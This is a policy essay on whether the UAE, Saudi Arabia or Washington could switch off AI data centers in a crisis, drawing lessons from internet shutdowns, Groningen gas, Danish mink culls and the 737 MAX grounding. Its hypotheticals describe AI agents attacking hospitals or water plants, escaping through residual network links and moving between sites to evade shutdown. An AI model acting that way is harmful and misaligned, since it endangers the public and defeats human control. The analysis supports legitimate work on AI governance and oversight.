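On May 15, 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt (GW) AI campus in Abu Dhabi, almost five times the capacity of the New Carlisle site in Indiana. Plans call for G42, the UAE's flagship AI company, to build the campus and for American companies to operate its data centers, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

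Saudi Arabia and the United States agreed on their own AI partnership that November. The US government authorized G42 and the Saudi champion, Humain, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each (Commerce Department, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). That is far below the plans for the UAE, which American media had reported would be able to import 500,000 advanced chips a year (Middle East AI News, *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*). An OpenAI site in Texas runs about 100,000 slightly older Nvidia chips on a little over 200 megawatts (MW) (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Compute Coalition*). At that rate, 35,000 chips would need only about 70 MW.

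The UAE has since obtained better terms. Under a US rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies can receive advanced AI chips without a license. Everyone else in the country still needs one. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless Washington extends it. If they haven't become "U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply again, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

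The rule doesn't explain what becoming a US company would involve. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that the condition has baffled American experts on export controls, and that G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company. The rule covers only the UAE, so it doesn't apply to Humain.

It isn't clear that any of the Abu Dhabi campus is running yet. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 developers still expected to start the first 200 MW by the end of the year, but nobody had said publicly how far the work had progressed. Everything after the first phase was still only planned. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises 500 MW in 2026. The 200 MW figure is more believable because the UAE's own ambassador in Washington, Yousef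 Al Otaiba, used it in May, when he said that the first chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, Humain has permission to buy 35,000 chips, but that doesn't show that it has installed them.

### What the hosts have promised

Most of the UAE's published promises are about who may use the chips. The 2025 agreement reserves the campus's computing capacity for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and commits both governments to stricter checks on customers. Under the July rule, chips can enter the UAE without a license only if the recipient and every end user are approved. The US Commerce Department also keeps an export control officer in the country.

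G42 and Humain accepted "rigorous security and reporting requirements" in return for the 2025 chip approvals, and the Commerce Department says it will monitor whether they comply. G42 is also testing a system that would show American officials in real time who is using its chips. The UAE Embassy says the system tracks every workload and quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, calling it a "voluntary framework".

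The UAE has also promised to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The bureau gives no sum. The $1.4 trillion that Emirati officials often cite covers all the investment the UAE has pledged in the United States over ten years.

The governments involved do not appear to have released the full text of either the US-UAE framework or the US-Saudi partnership. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) mentions "a set of joint commitments" without listing them. The Commerce Department's statement doesn't specify the conditions the department placed on G42 and Humain.

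The published terms don't stop either host from disconnecting a facility or oblige it to disconnect one at Washington's request. The nearest thing to such an obligation is the rule on end users, which could require G42 to cut off an unapproved customer. But a dangerous system might belong to an approved customer, in which case G42's tracking could show nothing wrong. The July rule also doesn't require G42 to switch off chips it already has if its approval lapses.

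A facility normally falls under the law of the country where it stands, and that country's government may be able to compel the company to alter its operations, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out. An unpublished clause could change this. In March 2026, Emirati officials told their American counterparts that they wanted closer alignment while preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026), so they probably don't think they have given up the right to switch off a facility in Abu Dhabi.

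### Data embassies

A host can give up some of this authority by allowing a data embassy, a facility on its soil where another state's law applies. Estonia has kept backups of important government records in Luxembourg under such an agreement since the late 2010s. Luxembourg's police can't enter and seize the machines as they could in an ordinary data center.

Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law for public comment in April 2025. It would let foreign governments and their companies keep data and run AI in the kingdom under their own law, on terms set mostly by agreements between Saudi Arabia and each foreign state. Until the law and an agreement under it are in force, Saudi law still applies to a campus tied to the United States.

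A host government could still disconnect a data embassy, because the power lines and network cables run through its territory. A promise not to enter the building does not oblige the host to keep supplying it, so a foreign government that wanted guaranteed supply would have to negotiate for it. Such a guarantee could slow the response to an emergency, because Saudi officials would have to consult the foreign government before cutting the power, or break a treaty.

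G42 sells something similar, which it calls "sovereign AI". Governments in the Middle East and Africa can run their AI on its computers and supposedly keep the legal and political control they would have at home. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership of G42 would "fatally compromise" the sales pitch that its data centers are not subject to US law.

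### If Washington wants a stop and the host resists

Suppose US intelligence finds that an AI system in Abu Dhabi is breaking into hospitals, and the Emirati government doubts the evidence. The table shows what each government would need in order to act, and who controls it.

| What matters | Who controls it | What it could do in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | State-backed Emirati companies | Stop a site, unless it has its own backup power |
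| Chips already in the UAE | G42 and the American companies on the site, within reach of Emirati police | Washington can't remove them without the host's help |
| Software | Whoever developed or operates the system | Washington can put pressure on American companies directly |
| Future chips | The US Commerce Department | Washington can withhold them for months or years |

If an American company still controlled the system, the US government might not need the UAE's help. It could order the company to stop running the system, much as it used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend two models. Because those controls applied only to foreign nationals, they may work better for a data center in Abu Dhabi than for one in Virginia.

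If the company had lost control, or if G42 was running its own model, Washington would need someone in Abu Dhabi to cut the power. It could press for this by threatening to withhold chips. The threat would be serious, because 96% of the planned campus will still need chips once the first 200 MW are running. A chip embargo takes months to hurt, but the threat could work within hours because Emirati leaders would consider the later loss when deciding. The threat would weaken as the campus filled up, until the chips needed replacing.

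The UAE could make threats too. EnterpriseAM notes that the country has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and that two of G42's shareholders, Microsoft and the investment firm Silver Lake, have influence in Washington. The United States also has military bases in the UAE, which have become more important since the US war with Iran began in 2026. Withholding chips from the campus would also hurt the American companies there. According to UAE Preferred, the State Department has called its commitment to supply the chips "ironclad", as long as the UAE can show that it meets security requirements. Those requirements aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether refusing to stop a dangerous system would violate them.

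Emirati leaders might also sincerely doubt Washington's motives. A government that has told G42 to become American or reapply for chips could seem to be using a safety warning to get more control over the company. American officials would be more convincing if they shared their evidence, and even more so if they had just shut down a similar system at home.

American ownership of G42 would help Washington in some of these cases, because US officials could put pressure on the company's managers directly. But the UAE would still control the electricity supply, and the ability to cut it would be more useful than that pressure if humans lost control of an AI system.

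Saudi Arabia is harder to assess because the published terms contain little detail. If Humain rents its computers to American companies, Washington could pressure those companies, as it could in Abu Dhabi. If Humain runs its own models, Washington would have to rely mainly on its control over the supply of future chips.

### If the host wants a stop and Washington resists

Suppose an American company's AI agents at the Abu Dhabi campus start interfering with the plants that supply the UAE's drinking water. The company says it has isolated the agents. Washington believes this, but the Emirati government doesn't and wants the campus switched off.

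The UAE could probably switch off the campus that day. State-backed companies supply the power, and if backup generators kept the building running, the police could go in and shut them off. Washington couldn't prevent this from a distance. But the company could restart the agents in Texas, and the water plants would be no safer. The UAE would then need Washington's cooperation, which might be harder to get after ignoring Washington's objections.

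Washington could retaliate by letting G42's chip approval lapse in April 2027. How likely this is would depend on why it thought the UAE had acted. Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry came to rely on facilities in one country, that country's government could use them as leverage over the United States in a diplomatic dispute. For the first few hours, Washington might be unable to tell a safety shutdown from an attempt at blackmail. An Emirati government with a real safety concern could make its motive clear by issuing a narrow, conditional order, which would also reassure investors.

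How strongly Washington objected to a shutdown would also depend on what the campus was used for. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that the United States should keep the training of the most advanced models at home or with its closest allies, and give other partners less powerful computing. If it follows this advice, the Abu Dhabi campus will mostly run finished models for customers in the region. A pause there would annoy those customers but do little to reduce the United States' lead over China. Washington would have a much stronger reason to object if the campus were training the next leading American model.

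### Would a few powerful leaders act faster?

The UAE's leaders could almost certainly order a shutdown faster than American officials could. They don't need a legislative vote or a local hearing, and they are unlikely to face a long court battle. The National reports that state-backed bodies plan power generation, transmission and much of the demand together. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chaired the country's AI council when it signed the 2025 deal, has also served as national security adviser and chairman of G42, so he could presumably reach everyone he needed quickly.

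The UAE's speed in building data centers is poor evidence that it would be willing to shut one down, because building serves the national strategy and a shutdown would interrupt it. Speed is also weak evidence that a government can act decisively. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center in the UAE takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 42 in Germany. But it takes only 24 months in the United States, where authority is much more divided.

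The same concentration of power means very few people could start a shutdown. The UAE has much less room for independent regulators like Ireland's, or for public pressure like that in Loudoun County. If the few leaders responsible for G42's success didn't want to believe a warning, no independent body could easily overrule them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want democracies to host most of the world's AI, argue that authoritarian governments are also more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures. An engineer in Abu Dhabi who noticed a problem might therefore have more trouble getting word of it to the country's leaders, even though they could act on it at once.

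National strategy gives the host government a reason not to switch off a campus, though a weaker one for a short shutdown than for a long one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data center with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, turning off the first 200 MW for two weeks would cost its operators and owners up to about $190 million in revenue, a loss the Emirati state could easily cover.

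A long closure would threaten far more than a short one. The UAE is building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that could supply 1 GW around the clock, and a $980 million gas plant specifically for data centers. At full size, the campus would use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now. Other customers could use some of the spare power, but the UAE would lose its main reason for building so much. The closure would also damage the country's claim to be a dependable place for other governments to run their AI.

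The war with Iran has changed the plan for the campus, which affects how easily the UAE could shut it down. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and Al Otaiba said in May that the government was reviewing its data centers and would strengthen those that needed it. Reuters reported in September, according to The National, that the UAE was turning the 5 GW campus into a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, with air defenses and duplicate power and cooling. Smaller sites would let the government disconnect one without losing the rest. But a site built to keep running after a missile hits its power supply is also harder to switch off on purpose, and if an AI system could move between sites, the government might have to shut down several at once.

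## What do internet shutdowns show about the losses governments accept?

The disputes over the Abu Dhabi campus are hypothetical, but many governments have already cut off internet access, which far more of their citizens depend on. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising repression meets global resistance*, counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025. That was the most since their publisher, the digital rights group Access Now, began counting in 2016.

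These shutdowns show that governments will accept a large economic loss at short notice. But ordinary people bore most of the loss, and the governments were often protecting themselves, so shutdowns are a poor guide to how governments would treat a powerful company's data center.

### How an order reaches the network

An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption that makes the internet, or a major messaging service, unusable for people in a particular place or group. A national shutdown covers the whole country, and a regional one covers a state, district or city.

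Officials usually shut down the internet by ordering the companies that run the networks to disconnect their customers. In March 2015, Pakistan told every mobile operator to stop service within five kilometers of a parade near Islamabad, which also affected a major hospital and an airport (West, 2016, *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*). Armies also cause some shutdowns directly, by bombing telecom equipment and jamming satellite signals.

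A government that orders shutdowns every year has practiced something close to blocking a data center's connections. But a censor can succeed without cutting every connection. During Iran's wartime shutdown in 2026, access to the global internet was about 1% of its earlier level, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. An AI system could escape through the remaining connections, even if they were too few to help a protest movement much.

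### Where and why

Myanmar had the most internet shutdowns in 2025, with 95 of the world's 313, followed by India with 65, Pakistan with 20, Russia with 19 and Iran with 11. Foreign governments or armed forces imposed 18 of the 313. The table lists the main triggers Rosson and Anthonio identified.

| Trigger | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
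| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| School and university exams | 11 | 6 |

Six shutdowns count under both elections and protests. The remaining hundred or so had other causes, such as religious holidays.

The triggers are what Access Now judged to be the real cause of each shutdown, which may differ from the official reason. Indian law requires officials to publish shutdown orders. In other countries, authorities acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns during protests, usually citing national security or public safety when they did.

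The total counts decisions to cut people off and doesn't measure how much disruption followed. Under Access Now's *KeepItOn data methodology*, a shutdown must last more than an hour to count, but one that lasts for years counts the same as one that lasts an afternoon. A planned series of cuts during an exam period counts once, while several snap decisions during protests count separately. Blocking a single messaging app also counts, and it counts again each year the block continues.

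Other organizations get very different totals. Surfshark, a company that sells software for getting around such blocks, found 81 new restrictions in 2025 and 47 continuing from earlier years, according to IT-Online's *Internet censorship affected 4,6bn people in 2025* (2026). Its figures for Asia include no new restrictions in Myanmar, where Access Now counted 95 shutdowns. Access Now thinks its Myanmar records miss many local shutdowns, because the fighting and arrests of activists make shutdowns hard to verify.

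### What a day offline costs

West, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, published the method that many later estimates of shutdown losses build on. He multiplies a country's GDP by the share that comes from the digital economy and by the fraction of the year that the internet was off. He also multiplies by the share of the population affected if the shutdown is regional, and by the share of people with mobile subscriptions if only mobile internet is off.

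Suppose a country has a GDP of $400 billion and gets 6% of it from the digital economy. That is $24 billion a year, or about $66 million a day. Ten days offline would cost about $660 million, or 0.16% of a year's GDP.

West then adds $1.54 of indirect loss for every dollar of direct loss, based on a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. This raises the cost in the example to about $167 million a day, or 0.42% of a year's GDP over ten days. The addition is doubtful for a short shutdown, because a supplier that depends on its internet customers can often manage without them for ten days.

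The monitoring group NetBlocks uses a calculator that builds on West's method. Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* gives a much lower estimate from 2016, a loss of 1% of daily GDP for a country with medium connectivity. In the example, that would be $11 million a day, a sixth of West's direct loss.

The Internet Society (2025), a nonprofit that promotes internet access, tries to measure the loss using countries' actual economic results. Its statistical model uses a country's conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns to predict how long its shutdowns last, then estimates how GDP changes with the predicted length. As an example, it calculates that a ten-day shutdown in India in 2021 would cost about $83 million. West's method, with the same GDP and his 5.6% digital share for India, would give about $15.6 billion before indirect losses,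 nearly 190 times as much.

With a gap that large, neither number is very reliable. The Internet Society's model assumes that elections affect the economy only by making shutdowns more likely, but investors may also delay decisions until they know who wins. The Internet Society also warns in *NetLoss Calculator* that the tool doesn't distinguish national shutdowns from regional ones. Its result for India may therefore reflect many small local shutdowns and understate the cost of disconnecting the whole country.

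West's method probably overstates the cost of short shutdowns, because it treats everything people would have done online as lost. Someone who can't order a curtain on Tuesday may order it on Thursday, or buy it in a shop. Some firms also find another connection.

The method may underestimate the cost of long shutdowns. West leaves out lost tax revenue and the lost confidence of investors and customers. *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* describes how blocking secure connections also disrupts payment systems and email at companies outside the digital economy. Small businesses that fail during a shutdown stay closed after access is restored.

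The formula can make repeated shutdowns look cheaper. An Iranian official said in February 2026 that the digital economy had shrunk from 4.72% of national output to about 4%, according to ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). He gave no reason, but ASL19, a digital rights group, suspects that earlier disruptions contributed. With Iran's GDP at about $371 billion, the lower share reduces the estimated direct loss from $48 million a day to about $41 million. If shutdowns caused the decline, the formula gives a lower estimate for the next shutdown because earlier ones had already damaged the digital economy.

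### Four cases

Egypt's government shut down the country's entire internet for five days in 2011 to disrupt mass protests. West cites an estimate by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that this cost $90 million, or $18 million a day. The government accepted that loss, but President Hosni Mubarak still fell from power that February.

Iran accepted a far larger loss. It first cut off the internet for about 20 days in January 2026, during protests in which thousands of people died. Access was starting to return when the United States and Israel attacked on February 28. The government then imposed a complete blackout and called it a military necessity, according to the Associated Press's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Service began to return on May 26, after 2,093 hours (about 87 days), according to Dovhaniuk's *Internet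 restored in Iran, but with restrictions*.

Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, put the direct loss from Iran's internet shutdown at $30–40 million a day and the total at up to $80 million. Over 87 days, the direct loss would be $2.6–3.5 billion, or 0.7–0.9% of a year's GDP. NetBlocks had estimated a similar $37 million a day in January, while a deputy minister said the loss was at most $4.3 million, according to The National's *View from Tehran* (2026). The deputy minister may have counted only the core of the digital economy, for which his ministry's estimate was about as low. The ministry's estimate including side effects was ten times higher.

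The communications minister announced the ministry's estimates on January 26, so the government knew roughly what a shutdown cost when it ordered a much longer one a month later. The war and an American blockade were already hurting the economy, which could have made the extra loss harder to bear or easier to overlook.

India's shutdowns are usually regional. In February 2016, during street protests, officials turned off mobile internet for more than a week in Rohtak, a district of about a million people in the northern state of Haryana. West puts the cost at $190 million, which can't be right for Rohtak alone, because it would mean a loss of about $190 per person, several times what the average Indian produced in a week. West must have assumed that the shutdown covered a much larger area. More recently, officials in Odisha state suspended mobile and broadband service across Malkangiri district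 for nearly seven days because of local unrest, according to the Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns*.

Iraq has shut down the internet nationwide to stop students from cheating on exams. West counted 22 shutdowns there between July 2015 and June 2016, though not all were related to exams. They lasted three hours on average, or 2.75 days in total, and cost an estimated $209 million. Most of that estimate comes from his multiplier, and people could have made up much of the lost business later the same day. In 2025, there were still 36 nationwide cuts during Iraq's exam periods and another 16 in the Kurdistan region.

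| Case | Time offline | Estimated loss | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | 5 days | $90 million | Protests |
| Rohtak, India, 2016 | More than a week, mobile only | $190 million, probably for a larger area | Protests |
| Iraq, 2015–16 | 2.75 days over 22 cuts | $209 million, including indirect losses | Partly exams |
| Iran, February–May 2026 | About 87 days | $2.6–3.5 billion, direct losses only | War |

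Iraq's government had a minor reason for shutting down the internet and usually restored it within hours, while Iran's leaders thought their survival was at stake and kept it off for months. This suggests that governments weigh the losses from a shutdown against their reasons for it, if only crudely. Their tolerance for these losses may be growing, since *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that shutdowns with no end date are becoming more common each year.

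Disconnecting an AI facility for a short time would lose less money than many of these shutdowns. Turning off the first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus for two weeks would reduce revenue by an estimated total of up to about $190 million. The country in the example above would lose that much in three days without internet, even before indirect losses.

### Who bears the loss

Whether a government accepts a loss depends less on its size than on who bears it. Iran's communications minister says about 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on the internet, but a home baker who sells through Instagram has no way to lobby the government. An AI campus has one owner and a few large customers, who can hire lobbyists and call a minister.

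After Iran's January blackout, organizations representing digital businesses met senior officials, which led to a service called "Pro Internet" that would keep selected companies online. By mid-April 2026, the Chamber of Commerce was inviting 91,000 holders of commercial cards to register. Companies had to prove their identity and explain why they needed access, and most of Iran's 90 million people stayed offline, according to Prinsloo, Solon and Newman in *Iran restores limited internet connectivity in rare move to stem war losses*. Senior officials already had SIM cards that gave them access to the global internet.

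Iran's government continued the shutdown but reduced the losses of the people best able to complain. The owner of an AI facility would ask for a similar exemption, which would defeat the purpose of disconnecting the facility. Still, Iran kept most of the companies it later exempted offline for more than six weeks. Business influence that slow would come too late to affect an emergency order lasting a few days.

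Some governments have blocked services to help large companies. In May 2016 Saudi Arabia blocked calls and messages on WhatsApp, Skype and other apps, mainly because telecom operators were losing revenue, according to local news reports. West estimates that this cost the country $465 million, nearly a fifth of his worldwide total for the year. The phone companies gained at their customers' expense, so the case doesn't show whether the government would have accepted the same loss if it had fallen on the phone companies.

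Brazil is a better comparison, because a judge there acted against a service with a powerful owner. In May 2016 he ordered five wireless operators to block WhatsApp after a dispute over user data that the company said it couldn't read. The block affected 100 million users for about a day and cost Brazil an estimated $39 million. Italy's data protection authority later blocked ChatGPT, also without needing approval from a minister responsible for growth. But neither order idled a building that the company had spent billions on, and WhatsApp's owner probably lost little, because the service was free.

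### Which hosts would do the same?

Authoritarian governments order most of the severe shutdowns, usually when they feel threatened. The UAE and Saudi Arabia each appear once in Access Now's count of shutdowns for 2025. An AI system that endangered their leaders' hold on power would give them the same motive that other governments have for cutting off the internet. They would have much less motive to stop a system that attacked hospitals abroad. Acting against an AI facility would also hurt their own national champions.

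India shows that democracies can get used to shutdowns too. It had 65 in 2025, its fewest since 2017, but it accounts for 920 of the 2,102 that Access Now has recorded worldwide since 2016, according to The Indian Express' *India recorded 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, highest among democracies*. Indian officials are used to ordering shutdowns and operators are used to carrying them out, so if an AI system caused a local emergency, officials might well cut off the whole district's internet, including the data center's. But a data center with its own satellite link or private cable could stay connected, and its machines would keep running even if it were cut off.

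The comparison is weakest for the United States and Ireland. Access Now recorded one shutdown in the United States in 2025, the first in its data, according to The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the surge of internet shutdowns in 2025*, and none in Ireland. Their governments have little practice in ordering shutdowns, and courts would probably scrutinize such orders more closely.

However, a democratic government that disconnected one dangerous AI system would anger fewer people than Iran's did by shutting down the internet. A national shutdown angers almost everyone who uses the internet, while disconnecting one system would mainly anger its owner and customers. An American president would have to overcome opposition from a powerful company, but probably not from the public. Many voters might even approve, particularly if the system had already harmed people.

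## What evidence has led governments to close valuable industries?

The people who lost most from internet shutdowns usually had little influence over the officials who ordered them. Governments have also had to decide whether to stop something they profited from or were proud of. The Netherlands faced this choice over its largest gas field, Denmark over mink fur, the United States over Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, and Quebec over asbestos.

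Governments have sometimes acted faster on weaker evidence. Denmark destroyed its mink industry within weeks based on early laboratory results, while Quebec kept supporting asbestos mines for more than half a century after doctors had linked the dust to lung cancer.

### The Groningen gas field

NAM, a company owned by Shell and ExxonMobil, began extracting gas from under the northern Dutch province of Groningen in 1963. The field has earned the Dutch state about €363 billion, according to the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen's *Groningers before Gas*. The two oil companies shared about €66 billion, so the state took around 84% of the revenue, based on figures in DutchNews.nl's *Damning report slams state, oil companies for Groningen gas failures* (2023). Gas revenue peaked in 1985, when it equalled 5% of the Dutch economy.

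Earthquakes do not occur naturally in the area, so one near the town of Assen in 1986 surprised experts. Meent van der Sluis, a geographer who lived there, blamed gas extraction. A spokesman for NAM, the gas company, called this a fairy tale. In 1990 a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which NAM used to defend itself, put the chance of a quake of magnitude 3 or more in the next 50 years at under 10%, but one struck in 2003. By then NAM and the national weather institute, KNMI, had accepted the link between gas extraction and earthquakes, after a joint study confirmed it in 1993.

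They still expected only slight damage. In 2004 KNMI estimated an 84% chance that the strongest possible quake would be no bigger than magnitude 3.9. Officials and company staff treated 3.9 as the maximum, despite the roughly one-in-six chance of a bigger quake. A NAM director told the inquiry that he had read the figure as "a solid upper limit".

In August 2012 a magnitude 3.6 quake, the strongest so far at the Groningen gas field, hit the village of Huizinge. Two employees of the mining regulator, State Supervision of Mines, then analyzed the field's quakes separately from those at other gas fields and concluded that much stronger ones were possible. In January 2013 the regulator warned that people could be killed and advised cutting production as quickly as realistically possible.

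Production instead rose to 54 billion cubic meters in 2013, well above the level of previous years. That spring, GasTerra, the company that sold the gas, told the economics ministry that it could still hold the year's total down, and officials told it to carry on. Its supervisory board, which included a government representative, later rated the year's sales performance ten out of ten.

The cabinet set the first cap, of 42.5 billion cubic meters, in 2014. The economics minister had proposed 40 billion, but the finance minister wanted a higher cap to help the budget. The cap fell to 33 billion in 2015, 27 billion in 2016 and 24 billion in 2017, according to VEMW (2022), an association of business energy users. Part of this reduction came after local authorities and residents' groups appealed, and the country's highest administrative court set a lower cap than the minister had.

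Another strong quake struck Zeerijp in January 2018. The regulator advised a cut to 12 billion cubic meters, but on March 29 the cabinet went further and announced that it would end extraction completely, probably by 2030. The minister told parliament that the financial consequences were secondary (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2018).

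The inquiry thought money still mattered a good deal. The state's total gas revenue had fallen from €15.3 billion in 2013 to €3.2 billion in 2017, or from about 2% of GDP to 0.4%. The economy had also recovered, and ministers hoped stopping production would reduce the cost of reinforcing houses. The government was therefore giving up far less in 2018 than it would have when the regulator first warned it. The earlier production cuts had caused some of the fall in revenue, so each one made the final decision a little easier.

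Normal production at the Groningen gas field ended in October 2023. The Senate approved permanent closure the following April, although this left huge reserves in the ground, according to Reuters' *Dutch Senate Approves Law to Permanently Close Shell, Exxon-Operated Groningen Gas Field*. The Senate's record, Eerste Kamer's *Stemming Beëindiging gaswinning Groningenveld* (2024), shows that only three parties voted against closure. One of them had wanted to keep the field available for emergencies.

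### Why residents' safety came last

The state and the oil companies ran the Groningen gas field through a partnership whose agreements stated only one aim, to make as much money from the gas as possible. The partners kept those agreements largely secret, and the main one became public only in 2018, after a Groningen resident found it in the national archives. The economics ministry was responsible for the public interest but also represented the state as a business partner. According to the committee of inquiry, the ministry's officials hardly considered residents' safety their concern.

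The ministry defended high production by saying that households and hospitals might otherwise run out of gas. Only GasTerra and the company that ran the pipelines knew how much gas the country needed. In November 2012 GasTerra told officials that 20 billion cubic meters of other gas could be converted to Groningen quality, which would have allowed a large cut in production, but the officials did not tell their minister.

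Converting more gas required a nitrogen plant that would cost about €500 million. In 2013, the state had earned that much from gas every 12 days. In 2016, the finance ministry refused to pay and left the decision to the next cabinet, which ordered a plant in 2018 at about the same estimated cost. The delay made later production cuts harder.

Officials would be in much the same position if they relied on an AI operator to tell them what a shutdown would disrupt. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would also have the same conflict of interest as the Dutch ministry.

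Pressure from outside the partnership changed the decision. Campaigners won in the administrative court and, in 2017, obtained a court order for an investigation into whether NAM was criminally liable. Shell and ExxonMobil had lobbied for years to keep production up, but the threat of prosecution gave them a reason to want the state to decide. They no longer wanted NAM to bear responsibility for the consequences, and that year both had plans for ending extraction.

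Residents are still living with the damage. By the end of 2022 they had filed more than 267,000 damage reports. The government has promised €22 billion over 30 years for repairs in the region, according to New Energy Coalition's *Senate approves Groningen Act*.

### Denmark's mink

Denmark was the world's leading exporter of mink fur and had 15 to 17 million mink, according to The Local (2022). In 2020 the animals began catching COVID-19 and passing it back to people.

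Danish officials considered killing all the country's farmed mink weeks before they had to. On September 22 the food and environment minister, Mogens Jensen, approved papers that listed a complete cull as one of three options, with a warning that it would require a new law, according to the Danish parliament's *Beretning om Minkkommissionens beretning* (2022), which quotes the official commission of inquiry. Papers for a meeting on October 1 included the same warning. That day, ministers chose the milder step of killing infected herds and any others within 7.8 kilometers. They also wanted preparations for a complete cull, but the commission found that nobody made them.

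In early November the national infectious disease institute reported mutations in the mink virus that might make vaccines less effective. On the evening of November 2, fur industry representatives told Jensen that a senior scientist at the institute had said mink could become "a new Wuhan". Ministers met at 9:30 the next night and decided to kill every mink in the country, including the breeding stock.

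Jensen's ministry had considered a way to keep some breeding animals. Seven minutes into the meeting, his adviser texted him that proposing it would make them look irresponsible, and he did not bring it up. He later testified that nobody at the meeting discussed the legal authority for the cull. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced the decision the day after the meeting.

The evidence was serious but very new. Danish scientists had found the most worrying variant in only 12 people, and on November 19 the health ministry said it had probably died out. The government could not have known this two weeks earlier, and if it had waited for certainty, the variant might have spread. But the decision was irreversible, and it also destroyed herds with no known infection.

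Jensen left office on November 19, and parliament passed the necessary law on December 21, more than a month after the cull began. The commission concluded that Jensen had learned of the missing legal authority on November 5, earlier than he told parliament, according to CPH Post's *PM's conduct was grossly misleading and clearly illegal* (2022). The Local's *Danish PM grossly misled during 2020 mink announcement* (2022) reports that the commission also found Frederiksen's announcement "grossly misleading". She apologized to the breeders but stood by the cull, according to DW's *Danish PM 'regrets mistakes' in 2020 mink cull decision* (2022). A party that had supported her government forced an early election over the affair in autumn 2022, and her Social Democrats won their best result in two decades.

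Denmark has paid its mink industry generously. In early 2021 the government expected its support to cost more than 19 billion kroner, according to Levant News' *Denmark set to pay billions in compensation to mink industry*. By April 2024 it expected to spend about 29.5 billion kroner (roughly $4 billion) in total, including its own administrative costs, according to the food ministry (Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri, 2024). That is a little over 1% of Denmark's annual GDP.

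A separate table from the Danish parliament, Folketinget, puts closure compensation for the farmers alone at 13.3 billion kroner. That averages about 13 million kroner, or around $2 million, for each of the country's roughly 1,000 mink farmers. The payments cover lost earnings up to 2030, even though the ban on keeping mink was temporary.

Hansen, an economist at the University of Copenhagen, writes in *Det danske minkerhverv* that the mink cull was the first time Denmark had in effect closed a large industry. He describes a messy process in which the strategy changed several times. Colgan and colleagues think officials who are frightened enough by a runaway AI system might ignore legal obstacles, as Danish officials did during the cull. A law prepared in October would have spared the government most of the scandal without slowing the cull.

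### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both cases, software that Boeing had added to the aircraft responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the MAX, estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. The estimate appears in an internal analysis from December 2018 that a congressional committee later made public. The FAA let airlines keep flying the MAX while Boeing worked on the software.

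China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later, without waiting for proof that the crashes had the same cause. The FAA said on March 12 that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but grounded it the next afternoon. According to AIN (2019), the FAA was the last authority in the world to act, hours after Canada.

Before the FAA grounded the MAX, analysts had refined satellite tracking data for the Ethiopian flight, which now looked much like the Lion Air flight. Investigators had also learned from the wreckage how the aircraft was configured just after takeoff. In its order, quoted in ATW's *FAA grounds MAXs, cites new data and physical evidence*, the FAA claimed only that the similarities "warrant further investigation of the possibility of a shared cause".

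The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX, one of America's most important exports, on evidence that two crashes might have shared a cause. That is a low standard of proof, but the FAA could accept it because the order was temporary. Acting FAA head Daniel Elwell said evidence from the ground had strengthened the case, according to PBS's *What new information led FAA to ground Boeing's 737 MAX jets*. However, other countries had already grounded the plane, so it is hard to know how much the new data mattered. Canada's transport minister, who had also received new information that morning, acted before the FAA did.

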